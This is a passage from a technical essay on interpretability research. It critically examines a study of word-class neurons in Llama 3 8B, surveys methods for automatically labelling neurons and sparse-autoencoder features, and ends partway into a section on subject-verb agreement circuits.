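The neurons in GPT-2 Large that raise the scores of " an" and " though" predict single words. In November 2025, Saki Norouzi and colleagues published the most direct search for neurons that predict a whole word class, using Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers (numbered from 1) with 14,336 neurons each. They concluded that about a hundred neurons in a single layer are enough to identify the class of the next word, and that the model depends on such neurons to choose that class.

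### The sentences

The British National Corpus has about 100 million words in six million sentences. The team cut these sentences at different points to get 20 million partial sentences, then drew 500,000 that had at least three words. They used GPT-4o-mini's continuations to filter out those where the class of the next word was ambiguous. The final set has 2,000 partial sentences followed by a noun, 2,000 by a verb, 500 by an adjective and 300 by an adverb. The team used half of each group to find the neurons and half to test them, and gave Llama 3 only text from the corpus.

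In sentences that pass such a filter, the last word or two often determines the class. For example, nearly every continuation of "She had decided to" starts with a verb. A neuron that only responds to "to" would do well on verbs, just as the invented noun neuron did well by responding to determiners. The team did not match the windows to rule this out.

The set also contains no sentences that precede a determiner, pronoun or preposition, so a neuron that is equally influential before nouns and pronouns would look like a noun neuron here. The team did not balance the words within each class either. If Llama's most probable word is "be" in many of the verb sentences, a neuron that promotes only "be" could look like a verb neuron.

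### Integrated gradients

The team scored each neuron by its contribution to the prediction, using a method called integrated gradients. They took the version for single neurons from Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, who had adapted it to gated blocks like Llama's. Let $\bar f$ be the neuron's activation on a sentence, and let $P(f)$ be the probability of the model's answer when the neuron has the value $f$ instead. The score is

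$$\bar f\int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar f)\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{\bar f}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} P'\!\left(\frac{k}{m}\,\bar f\right)$$

where $P'$ is the slope of $P$. The sum on the right measures the slope at $m$ evenly spaced values between zero and the actual activation. Saki Norouzi and colleagues used ten.

Integrated gradients uses several values because the slope at the actual activation can be misleading. Suppose the probability rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.7 as the neuron's value goes from 0 to 2, then stays at 0.7. If the actual value is 4, the slope there is zero, so an attribution score that uses only that slope, like the one Shilov and colleagues used, would also be zero. The average slope between 0 and 4 is 0.1, so integrated gradients gives the neuron a score of 4 × 0.1 = 0.4.

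If we scale one neuron at a time, its score is exactly how much the probability would fall if we set that neuron to zero, because integrating a slope gives the difference between the two end points. But Llama 3 8B has 458,752 neurons, and scoring them individually would take about 4.6 million gradient calculations per sentence. Scaling all the neurons in a layer together takes only 320, which is the only practical option for thousands of sentences. The scores in a layer then add up to the effect of silencing the whole layer, but one neuron's score may differ from the effect of removing only that neuron.

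Saki Norouzi and colleagues define $P$ as the probability that the predicted word belongs to a given class, but do not explain how they calculate it, which also affects what a high score means. If they added up the probabilities of all nouns, a high score would mean that the neuron is tied to nouns in general, but if they used only the most probable word, it could mean that the neuron is tied to a single noun, such as "coffee".

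Scores can also be negative. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) uses the same formula and also treats large negative scores as a sign of strong influence. Saki Norouzi and colleagues seem to rank neurons from the highest score down, which would leave out neurons that make the answer much less probable, such as the suppression neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2.

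### From scores to key neurons

For each sentence, the team kept the highest-scoring 5% of neurons in each layer, or about 717. For each of the four word classes, they then took the 100 neurons in each layer that appeared most often in this top 5%. The four lists overlapped heavily, so each layer had 150 to 246 different neurons out of a possible 400, and the full shortlist had 6,623.

The team then used the chi-squared test to remove neurons that have high scores regardless of what comes next. Take an invented neuron that makes the top 5% in 300 of the 1,000 noun sentences, 220 of the 1,000 verb sentences, 50 of the 250 adjective sentences and 30 of the 150 adverb sentences. That is 600 appearances. If class made no difference, we would expect them to divide into 250, 250, 62.5 and 37.5, so

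$$\chi^2 = \frac{50^2}{250}+\frac{(-30)^2}{250}+\frac{(-12.5)^2}{62.5}+\frac{(-7.5)^2}{37.5} = 10+3.6+2.5+1.5 = 17.6$$

With four classes, any value above 7.8 has a p-value below 0.05. This neuron's p-value is about 0.0005, so it passes. But a noun follows in only half of the sentences where the neuron is in the top 5%, compared with 42% of all sentences, a lift of 1.2. With this much data, the test can detect a slight preference, so a neuron that passes may still be a poor guide to the next word's class.

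In the study itself, 5,228 of the 6,623 neurons (79%) passed. About 5% would have passed if none were related to word class. Chance can't explain this gap, so the next word's class affects which neurons have high scores.

Saki Norouzi and colleagues also tried a test of independence, which counts the sentences where the neuron was not in the top 5% as well as those where it was. Its value is the first test's value divided by $1-p$, where $p$ is the share of all sentences in which the neuron is in the top 5%. For the invented neuron, $p$ is 0.25 and the value rises from 17.6 to 23.5. The two tests differ most for neurons that are in the top 5% for most sentences. In layer 20, almost the same number of neurons pass each test (186 and 193 of 209), but in layer 32, 97 of 202 pass the first test and 177 pass the test of independence. Many neurons in the last layer therefore probably have high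 scores on most sentences and favour some classes only slightly.

The team concluded that neurons for grammar are spread over all the layers. Their method would have produced this result for almost any model, because it selects the top 5% of neurons in each layer and then 100 neurons per class from each layer. Ranking the neurons from all layers together would show whether some layers matter more, as Shilov and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B suggest.

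### Predicting the class from the key neurons

On the other half of the sentences, the team calculated the scores again and trained a classifier for each layer. The classifier's input is a list of zeros and ones showing which of the layer's key neurons are in the top 5% for a given sentence, and its output is the class of the next word. The classifier is a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates the classes. Straight and curved boundaries worked about equally well.

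| Layer (of 32) | Key neurons | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181 | 0.73–0.77 | 0.65–0.71 |
| 10 | 101 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.58–0.61 |
| 16 | 175 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 24 | 231 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.88 |
| 32 | 97 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.82–0.84 |

*Results on test sentences. Ranges cover different versions of the classifier.*

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the four classes, so adverbs count as much as nouns. A classifier that always answered "noun" would be right in about 42% of cases but have a macro F1 of only 0.15, far below the score of every layer.

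Always guessing one class is a weak baseline, however. A stronger one would predict the next word's class from the last word or two of the window, without using Llama. The team doesn't report such a baseline, and it could do very well on unambiguous sentences. Layer 1 scores higher than layer 10 even though it has context from only one attention block, so such simple cues could account for much of the early layers' accuracy.

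Small differences between layers mean little. The test set has 480 sentences, about 30 of which precede an adverb. With a test set this size, an accuracy of 0.69 has a margin of error of about four points, and an accuracy of 0.91 has a margin of nearly three. The rise between layers 10 and 16 is too large to be noise, but the difference between layers 24 and 32 may be noise.

In nearly every layer, the published scores are the same to two decimal places before and after the chi-squared filter, on both training and test sentences. This is true even in layer 32, where the filter removes more than half of the classifier's inputs. The scores are also the same for the test of independence, which keeps a different set of neurons. Different inputs would almost certainly change some of these numbers, so the tables may repeat a single set of results. It is therefore unclear whether the accuracy of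 0.91 in layer 32 came from 97, 177 or all 202 neurons.

Accuracy doesn't depend much on the number of neurons shortlisted per class. In layer 32, it was 0.84 to 0.86 with 50 neurons per class instead of 100, and 0.92 or 0.93 with 200.

### How the answer can leak into the scores

The classifier's inputs are attribution scores rather than activations, and the team calculated these scores from the model's output. Scoring a neuron in layer 10 requires running the sentence through all 32 layers, choosing the answer whose probability is to be explained, and tracing the gradient of that probability back to layer 10. The score therefore depends on the chosen answer as well as on the neuron's activation.

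Two hypothetical neurons in layer 10 always have an activation of 1. The output weights of one raise the scores of all nouns, and those of the other raise the scores of all verbs. Their activations contain no information about the next word. But when the model's answer is a noun, the first neuron gets a positive attribution score and the second a negative one, and when the answer is a verb, the signs are reversed. A classifier given only which neuron had the higher attribution score would be right every time, but it would be getting the class from the gradient, which is computed starting from the answer.

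Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, analysed this kind of leakage for methods that score a model's inputs, including integrated gradients. They proved that if the scores explain the true label, the highest-scoring inputs can predict that label better than all the inputs together, because inputs that count against the label get low scores and are left out. In their example, a patient has a 55% chance of readmission based on a hospital note. If an explanation leaves out the word "denies" from "denies chest pain", the chance may appear to be 80%. Which inputs are chosen can also reveal the label, regardless of what those inputs contain, and Saki Norouzi and colleagues gave their classifier only this kind of information.

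Jethani and colleagues also proved that scores for the model's own predicted label cannot leak the true label in this way on average, because the prediction is calculated from the input. For Llama, this means that the scores can't reveal more about the next word than the whole text does. It doesn't establish how much of that information layer 10 contains, because a gradient that has passed back through layers 11 to 32 can reflect what those layers computed. The team's choice of label would also make little difference, since the filter kept only sentences where the corpus word and Llama's prediction are likely to belong to the same class.

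Testing on new sentences doesn't solve this problem, because the team also calculated the scores for those sentences from Llama's output. In practice, no one can use the classifier to predict the next word's class, because Llama must already have produced its answer.

Leakage could also explain part of the rise in mean accuracy from 0.73 in the first five layers to 0.92 in the last five. Saki Norouzi and colleagues conclude that the link between neurons and grammar becomes clearer in later layers. But neurons in later layers are fewer steps from the answer, so their scores may depend more directly on the word that the model predicts. Power's classifiers for GPT-2 small don't have this problem, because they used only vectors from the forward pass. With them, Power also found information about the next word's grammar mainly in the second half of the network. The pattern in Llama may be similar,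 but these scores can't confirm it.

A simple check would be to train the same classifiers on the neurons' activations. Another would be to calculate every attribution score for one fixed word, such as "the", whatever the model predicts. If accuracy in layer 10 remained near 0.69, that layer's neurons would contain information about the next word's class.

### Switching the key neurons off

The ablation avoids leakage because it directly measures a change in the model's output. The team switched off all 5,228 key neurons (1.1% of the total) at once and counted how often the predicted word changed class. They then repeated this with randomly chosen neurons, matching the number of key neurons in each layer.

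| Class of the next word | Class changed, key neurons off | Class changed, random neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |

The average is 41.2% for the key neurons and 3.6% for the random ones. The team reports 200 test sentences per class, but the half of the data set aside for testing has only about 150 that precede an adverb. Some adverb sentences must therefore have come from elsewhere, possibly from the half the team used to select the neurons. The difference between the averages is far too large to be explained by these extra sentences.

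Switching off the key neurons should do more damage than switching off random ones, even if none of the key neurons has anything to do with word class. The key neurons were shortlisted for their high attribution scores, which estimate how much a neuron contributes to the prediction, and most random neurons contribute very little.

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows how uneven this influence can be. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, setting five units to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.9 to about 1.5 million. Most of the study's critical units are dimensions of a feed-forward block's output rather than neurons in the strict sense. Hidden units were less critical, but their influence was still very uneven. In Llama 3.2 1B, switching off the ten most sensitive hidden units raised perplexity from 17.9 to 73.6, and switching off the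 top 100 raised it only to 77.6. A random sample of 1.1% of the units would include none of the top ten about 90% of the time.

The chi-squared filter doesn't solve this problem, because it keeps neurons that are important everywhere and slightly more important for verbs. The study's 1,395 neurons that made the shortlist but failed the filter would be a better control, since they also had high attribution scores but were less connected to word class. Switching off these neurons and, separately, an equal number of key neurons from the same layers would show how much of the damage depends on word class.

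Chen and colleagues used stricter controls when they introduced the method. They looked for neurons in Llama 2 7B that help answer particular questions, then checked whether switching them off also affected unrelated questions. On questions about six school subjects, switching off neurons chosen by attribution alone changed the probability of the right answer 1.1 times as much for related questions as for unrelated ones. This ratio rose to 5.6 when the team gave less weight to neurons that recurred across questions and removed those shared by more than 30% of them. On questions in six languages, it rose from 2.2 to 36. The common neurons were mostly in the top layers, and several promoted frequent words such as "in" and "and", or the letters of the answer options. High attribution scores alone are therefore weak evidence that a neuron is specific to anything.

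The grammar study has no equivalent of the unrelated questions. Because the team removed the neurons for all four classes together, the results can't show that any of them is specific to nouns. Testing this would require removing the neurons for each class separately and measuring the effect on all four kinds of sentence. If the noun neurons are specific to nouns, removing them should mainly disrupt nouns. Such comparisons are easier in studies of subject-verb agreement, because the two forms of a verb are a natural pair.

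*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) illustrates why doing more damage than random neurons when removed is not enough to show that a set of neurons has a specific role. It describes two sets of units, each linked to a different language disorder. Removing 0.5% to 2% of the units from either set did more damage than removing random units. But in OLMo, which like Llama 3 8B uses all its parts for every token, removing units from either set led to similarly low test scores. The two sets were easier to tell apart in a model that sends each token through only some of its parts.

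The differences between the classes are also hard to interpret. Nouns changed class least often, which could mean that Llama has fewer or weaker noun neurons, or that a damaged model tends to fall back on nouns, so noun sentences keep their class by default. The study counts how often the class changed but not what it changed to. A breakdown of the new classes would help to distinguish these explanations, and would show whether the damaged model still writes plausible text or only fragments.

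The study provides good evidence that the neurons with the most influence on Llama's prediction differ according to the class of the next word. It also shows that a small set of these neurons together has a large effect on which class the model predicts. Both findings could be true even if no neuron were for nouns in general. The set of 5,228 neurons could consist of units for "be", for words after "to" and for many other narrow patterns that are more common before one class than another. Reading the windows of the highest-scoring neurons would be a good way to find out, but the study doesn't include any.

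### The comparison with the brain

Saki Norouzi and colleagues compare their results to the human brain, where they say different neurons process different grammatical categories. They refer in particular to studies of patients with brain damage. The strongest evidence of this kind is a double dissociation, where some patients have more trouble with nouns and others with verbs. *Clustering the lexicon in the brain*, a meta-analysis of brain studies, cites a report on three patients. Two had temporal lobe damage and difficulty retrieving nouns, and the third had frontal lobe damage and difficulty retrieving verbs.

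The Llama experiment removed the neurons for every class at once, so it cannot show whether each set of neurons affects its own class more than the others. The separate removals described above could produce a double dissociation, but nobody has reported one for these neurons.

The evidence from the brain is disputed. *Noun and verb processing in aphasia* describes support for partly separate systems for the two classes, with verbs relying more on the left frontal cortex and nouns on left temporal regions. It also cites patients whose trouble with verbs came from damage elsewhere, which suggests that the two classes share large areas. *Neural Representation of Chinese Word Classes* adds that a difference between nouns and verbs need not be grammatical. Verbs often describe actions, and nouns for actions can behave more like verbs than like other nouns. In some studies, patients' trouble with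 verbs shrank or disappeared once researchers accounted for word frequency and how easy the words were to picture. The same alternative explanations apply to Llama, where they would be easier to test because a researcher can choose thousands of nouns and verbs of equal frequency.

The team also found that some key neurons in layer 20 belonged to a single class while others were shared between classes, and compared this with specialisation and overlap in the brain. Almost any network would show some of both if its most influential units were listed for each of four classes, so the resemblance is too general to be informative.

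In a more detailed comparison of models and patients, *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026), researchers set to zero parts of the weight matrices in five models with about a billion parameters each. They checked the output for 21 symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language abilities through brain damage, and compared it with 6,000 texts from patients and healthy speakers. The damaged models showed the full range of symptoms, but the overall rate and combination differed greatly from those of patients. Some kinds of damage resembled certain types of aphasia more than others did. Roll and colleagues conclude that aphasia symptoms depend on how a system learns and processes language, and don't arise the same way whenever a language system breaks down.

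They also warn that zeroing weights can put a model into states unlike any that occurred in training, so they treat such damage as a stress test rather than a description of what a part normally does. Replacing weights with averages instead of zeros gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the results were due to the choice of zero. In their models, damage to early layers caused a disproportionate share of the problems with grammar and meaning. Saki Norouzi and colleagues switched off neurons in all 32 layers together, so their ablation cannot show whether the same is true of Llama 3 8B.

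## Windows read by language models

Twenty windows for each of the 5,228 key neurons in Llama 3 8B add up to more than 100,000 stretches of text to read. Since 2023, researchers have given this kind of work to other language models, which can label every neuron in a network. Labels are now easy to produce, so most of the difficulty is in checking them.

### Explain, simulate, score

In May 2023, OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write them. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure. The team ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 excerpts and found the ones that activated each neuron most. GPT-4 received these as a list of tokens with their activations and wrote a short explanation. A second copy of GPT-4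 then received only the explanation and some text, and guessed the neuron's activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the guesses $s$ and the true activations $a$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(s,a)}{\sigma_s\,\sigma_a}$$

A score of 1 means that the guesses rise and fall exactly with the activations. If we treat the invented noun neuron from the first section as simply on or off, guessing "on" before every noun would score 0.26 and guessing "on" at every determiner would score 0.54, so the better label gets the higher score.

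The team also had a stricter score, which tests whether the guesses can stand in for the neuron. It replaces the neuron's activations with the guesses and measures how far the model's predictions move, compared with how far they move when the neuron always has its average value:

$$1 - \frac{\text{change in predictions with the guessed values}}{\text{change in predictions with the average value}}$$

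This was expensive to compute, so they mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

Most scores were low. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, gives an average of about 0.15. OpenAI reports that just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, scored 0.8 or more. Scores fell with depth, and the average in layer 10 was 0.147. The team also searched layer 10 for directions that were easy to explain, adjusting them to raise the score, and these averaged 0.718. The adjustment makes the comparison uneven, but the result fits the idea that some properties do not line up with single neurons. Human labels scored somewhat better than GPT-4's but still poorly, so the labelling is probably not the only problem, and many neurons may have no short description.

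High scores can be misleading too. One member of the team found a neuron for "stop" in "don't stop" and noticed that the labels tended to be too broad. The label "stop" would cover every case where this neuron fires, and it would rarely be wrong on random text because the word seldom appears there.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the labels for the best-scoring 0.6% of neurons on new sentences and found an average F1 of only 0.56. When the team replaced a neuron's activation on one input with its activation on another, the model's behaviour rarely changed as the label predicted.

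These labels describe only what activates a neuron. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. That neuron could help the model predict a capital letter or keep a count of sentences.

Newer work is more favourable to neurons. Shilov and colleagues cite *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which found that short descriptions of neurons could predict their strong activations in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters.

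### Neuron to Graph

A label can also be a small program, which is easier to test than a phrase. *Neuron to Graph* builds one for each neuron from excerpts that activate it strongly. The method finds the token with the highest activation in an excerpt and keeps only as much of the preceding text as the neuron needs to reach half of that activation. It then blanks out the remaining tokens one at a time to see which ones affect the activation. A second model, DistilBERT, suggests replacements for these important tokens, and the method keeps those that still activate the neuron at least half as much. It then merges the results into a graph. One graph predicts that a neuron will fire on "except" when certain words come before it.

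The researchers tested the method on a six-layer model with 3,072 neurons per layer. They took the 20 strongest excerpts for each neuron, built the graph from ten and tested it on the other ten. They counted any activation above half the neuron's maximum as a firing. Precision here is the share of the graph's predicted firings that were real. The first baseline lists every token on which the neuron had been active. The second also requires the five preceding tokens to match.

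| Layer | Graph: precision | Graph: recall | Graph: F1 | Token list: F1 | Token list with context: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The graphs beat both baselines in every layer, but their F1 fell by almost half between the first layer and the last. Neurons in later layers needed more of the preceding text and responded to a wider range of tokens. The results are probably better than they would be for most models, because this one has an activation function designed to make each neuron respond to one thing. Both sets of excerpts came from each neuron's strongest firings, so the test shows little about weaker firings.

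A more basic limitation for word classes is that a graph contains specific tokens, and ten excerpts contain only a few of the tens of thousands of English nouns. Even a neuron that fired on every noun and nothing else would get a graph with low recall. The low scores in later layers could therefore come partly from neurons that respond to broad classes in a simple way. Each path in the graph also ends at the token where the neuron fires, so the graph of a next-word neuron would show only the contexts before the next word, not the word itself.

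### Different labels for the same unit

The public website Neuronpedia collects labels from people and models. A user described neuron 2167 in layer 6 of GPT-2 small (layers are numbered 0 to 11) as the noun in phrases of the form "[location] [noun]", such as "resident" in "Campbell resident David D'Amico". GPT-4 Turbo labelled the same neuron "names and titles related to people in various fields", and neither label has a score.

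In the user's example, the human label predicts that the neuron fires at "resident", while the machine label fits "David" and "D'Amico" better. GPT-4 Turbo seems to have described what the excerpts are about rather than where the neuron fires.

The human label also leaves open whether this is a next-word neuron for names, since a name often follows "Campbell resident" in newspaper text. Comparing "Campbell resident David" with "Campbell resident who" would not help, because the window up to "resident" is the same in both, and so is the activation. A useful test would have to change the earlier text. For example, a name is likely after "said Campbell resident" but not after "every Campbell resident". If the neuron fires equally at "resident" in both, it probably tracks the noun rather than the name.

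A second case is a feature of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 42 layers. Neuronpedia lists it as feature 429 of the 131,072 in a sparse autoencoder for the output of layer 24 (counting from 0). GPT-4o-mini labelled it "specific nouns and the contexts in which they appear" and added a remark about hierarchies and identifiers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labelled it "only [NOUN]".

The first label is much too broad. The feature is active on 0.051% of tokens, or about 1,600 of the 3.1 million in Neuronpedia's sample. If a quarter of all tokens were nouns, it could respond to at most 0.2% of them. The second label is narrow enough to be plausible, but it can be read in two ways. The feature could fire on "only" when a noun is likely to come next, or on the noun that follows "only". The ten tokens it promotes most include "seems", "allowed" and "can" but no clear noun. This is weak evidence against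 the first reading, because the feature hardly promotes any of the ten.

The two labellers received different information. The older one, Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*, uses OpenAI's list of tokens and activations, which includes the words after a firing but doesn't mark them separately. The newer one, Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, shows the 24 tokens around each peak. It also lists the peak tokens, the tokens immediately after them and the ten tokens that the feature promotes most. If the list of peak tokens repeats "only" and the list of following tokens contains a different noun each time, the pattern is easy to see. In a long excerpt, the same nouns could look like the topic. But the newer labeller also uses a different model and asks for shorter, more specific labels, so the list of following tokens may explain only part of the difference. Running the same model with and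 without that list would show how much it contributes.

Another Neuronpedia entry includes the labeller's reasoning, which shows how such a model can use the tokens after the peak. The ten windows came from famous titles. The feature peaked at "Importance" in *The Importance of Being Earnest*, "Kill" in *To Kill a Mockingbird* and "Zebra" in *A Zebra in Lion Country*. The peak tokens have little in common, but the surrounding text suggests "famous titles". After considering the next tokens ("of", "a", "in"), the labeller chose "famous titles and their continuation". The last three words add almost no information, since any word inside a title has a continuation.

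The model also repeatedly described the peaks as the first words of titles, although none of the ten is. It did not mention that nine of the ten next tokens are function words, which matters more here. The exception is "History" in *A Brief History of Time*. The feature may anticipate function words, or titles may tend to have them in these places. Distinguishing these explanations would require title words that precede nouns and verbs.

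A feature of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia is a better candidate for a next-word unit. It comes from the vectors that Power called layer 8, where the grammar of the next word was easiest to read. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled it "prepositions and articles followed by specific nouns or actions", which describes both the current word and the next. The tokens it promotes most include "hostilities", "goods", "funds", "these" and "those", all of which can begin the object of a preposition. "These" cannot follow an article, so the label is probably wrong about articles. The feature is active on only 1.1% of tokens, and prepositions are much more common than that in English, so it must also depend on something else. Comparing windows that end in the same preposition, some where the feature fires and some where it doesn't, would show whether it anticipates nouns.

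### What the strongest windows leave out

Most of these labels come from a unit's strongest activations. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much such a label can depend on the choice of text. They studied the 768 dimensions of BERT's last layer, at a special token that represents the whole sentence. Among questions from the website Quora, those that activated dimension 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activated it most strongly began with dates and described historical events. In novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

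Six annotators read the ten strongest sentences for each of 25 dimensions and 33 random directions, along with 29 random sets of ten sentences. Two annotators read each set. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the dimensions and 82% of the random directions, but for only 14% of the random sets. The patterns usually changed with the text, and each dimension had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections.

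Random directions did as well as single dimensions of a layer's output, which is unsurprising. The hidden units of a feed-forward block may behave differently, but the team did not test them.

Part of the problem is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest in a given direction often resemble one another even if the direction has no meaning. A few unusual sentences also recur across the top-ten lists. In the Quora questions, the most distant 1% of sentences filled 48% of all places in those lists, although the illusion persisted when the team left them out. Neuronpedia's windows can also repeat. In one set of ten, four peaks fell on "locked" in the same text, so the set contained fewer than ten independent examples.

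This illusion may affect grammar less than topic. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each dimension's activations into five bands and counted how often each token occurred in each band. For 1.9% of token-dimension pairs, the count rose or fell steadily across the bands in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance. The tokens that did this most often included "can", "is", "are" and "was". These words are frequent, which makes their trends easier to detect, but they also occur in every kind of text. A word-class study can therefore read windows from novels, court rulings and web pages separately and keep only the labels that fit all of them.

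Windows with weaker activations should also help. OpenAI found that adding them to the examples for GPT-4 lowered the score, but the score depends heavily on strong activations, which gives an advantage to labels that describe only those. A label that also covers weaker activations may be less tidy but more accurate. Testing this requires scoring the label on text sampled from the whole range of activations.

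### Reading the weights

It is also possible to do without windows. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object that windows show when a feature is active but not what it changes in the model. They read features from the weights alone. Each feature has input weights $e_i$, which determine when it is active, and a direction $d_i$, which it adds to the layer's vector. Comparing these with the model's token vectors gives two lists of scores:

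$$\ell^{\text{in}}_i = W_E\,e_i \qquad\qquad \ell^{\text{out}}_i = \mathrm{Norm}(d_i)\,W_U$$

Here $W_E$ contains the vectors of the input tokens, and $W_U$ converts a vector into scores for the next token. The first list shows which input tokens tend to activate the feature. The second list, much like congruence in GPT-2 Large, shows which next tokens the feature promotes.

Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and vectors, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the first layers met this standard for output tokens, but more than half did in the last layer. For input tokens, the share was high in the first layers and became negligible after the first third of the network. Many features in the middle layers are therefore hard to interpret from either input or output tokens. They also found that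 features in these layers have their greatest influence on attention, which could explain why the features don't match particular tokens.

The readings predict effects on the output. The two researchers switched off 100 semantic features in each of several layers, one at a time, and measured the change in the score of each feature's top token. They compared this with the change from switching off another feature of equal strength at the same position. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the layer.

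However, these criteria would miss a feature that promotes a whole word class, such as all nouns, because nouns have neither a common spelling nor closely related meanings, and the feature's effect would be spread over thousands of tokens. One of the features that met the criteria promotes "Trust", "distrust" and "mistrust", which are variants of one word. A better measure for noun features would be the average output score of all nouns minus the average for other words. The Gemma and GPT-2 features above could both be scored this way without using any windows.

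### Neuron groups and the effects of removing them

In the most recent of these studies, by Shilov and colleagues, the labeller receives predictions made with and without the neurons in question. The researchers first looked for groups of neurons, which they call communities, in Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 10 million prompts, they took the five neurons with the highest attribution scores in each of the first 30 of the model's 32 layers. Then they linked pairs of neurons that appeared together unusually often.

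For example, suppose two neurons each appear on 1% of the 10 million prompts. By chance, they would appear together on about 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32. If they appeared together on 1,300, they would be more than nine standard deviations above chance. The team kept links that were more than eight standard deviations above chance. They then used an algorithm to divide the network of links into groups, running it at six settings that favour larger or smaller groups. They kept groups of up to 128 neurons and set aside 17 neurons that were influential on many prompts of all kinds.

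A group had to pass three tests on new prompts. First, removing it had to change the predictions substantially (a KL divergence of at least 0.7). Second, keeping it while switching off nearly everything else in the feed-forward blocks of the same layers had to leave the predictions almost unchanged (a KL divergence of at most 0.2). Third, switching off the group as well had to change the predictions, because any group would pass the second test in layers where these blocks barely affect the predictions.

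Most groups are small. Many have fewer than ten neurons in two or three layers, though some span about 15 layers. Groups with at most 16 neurons can account for the contribution of at least one layer on 6.7% of new prompts. If the same group must account for twelve or more layers, even the full collection covers only 3.3% of them.

| What the group does | Neurons | Layers | End of the prompt | Top prediction | After removal |
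|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects plural "-s" | 9 | 0–6 | "Finally, some NGOs" | "are" (13%) | "leaders" (53%) |
| Detects the adverb ending "-ly" | 8 | 0–1 | "two independent normally" | "distributed" (100%) | "variables" (99%) |
| Chooses "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | 0–29 | "so that there" | "are" (100%) | "is" (65%) |
| Suppresses "fraction" | 2 | 29 | "we could conceivably give" | "fractions" (21%) | "fractions" (74%) |

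The group for "-ly" is the closest to a word-class unit. Without it, Llama continues as if the text said "normal" instead of "normally", and predicts a noun instead of a participle. The group seems to provide information about the current word that affects the class of the next. It may represent adverbs, or only the letters "-ly". Testing it on "often" and "seldom", adverbs without the ending, and on "friendly" and "costly", adjectives with it, would help show which.

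To label each group, the team gave GPT-5.6 Terra up to 100 prompts on which the group had passed the tests. For each prompt, the labeller received the last 200 characters, the actual next token, and the model's top three predictions with and without the group. The predictions without the group make suppression easy to recognise. From the text windows alone, the last group in the table could appear to promote "fractions".

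GPT-5.6 Terra classified 5,281 groups from one of the six settings. Only 2.9% of them, or about 150, were grammatical, but they accounted for 15.3% of the prompts that the classified groups explained, so a few grammatical groups are useful in many places. Common phrases, such as "each other", made up 42.3% of the groups and 31.3% of the prompts. The grammatical groups still explain only a small part of the model's behaviour. All the groups from this setting together cover 5.7% of new prompts, and about 15% of that is less than 1% of all prompts.

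These percentages are approximate. Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be wrong or too broad. They also told GPT-5.6 Terra in its instructions roughly how common two of the categories should be. They had added about 99,000 prompts that precede determiners, prepositions and pronouns in other languages, which may have made grammatical groups easier to find.

More importantly for word classes, the labeller had to choose from a fixed list of categories, which includes agreement, word endings and the choice of articles but has no category such as "promotes nouns". A group that promotes nouns would have received another label, so the 2.9% does not estimate how many groups are tied to a word class. Tagging the top word's class in the existing predictions, before and after each removal, could provide that estimate. It would show which groups change the class, and whether they do so in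 the same direction across many different words.

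## Number and word class in agreement and garden-path circuits

To learn what a unit does, and not only when it is active, researchers can start with a choice the model must make, such as between "have" and "has", and look for the units that the choice depends on. Those units and the connections between them form a circuit. Subject-verb agreement suits this approach because it is easy to write pairs of sentences that differ only in the number of the subject, and the correct verb is clear.

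### Tracing the choice between "have" and "has"

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traces how the base version of Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" calls for "have", while "The secretary near the cars" calls for "has". The nearest noun, "cars", is plural in both prompts, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get the second one wrong.

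The team measured the model's choice as $m$, the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the other form. They then estimated how much each neuron contributes to $m$ at each word:

$$\text{attribution} = \bigl(v(x) - v(x')\bigr)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

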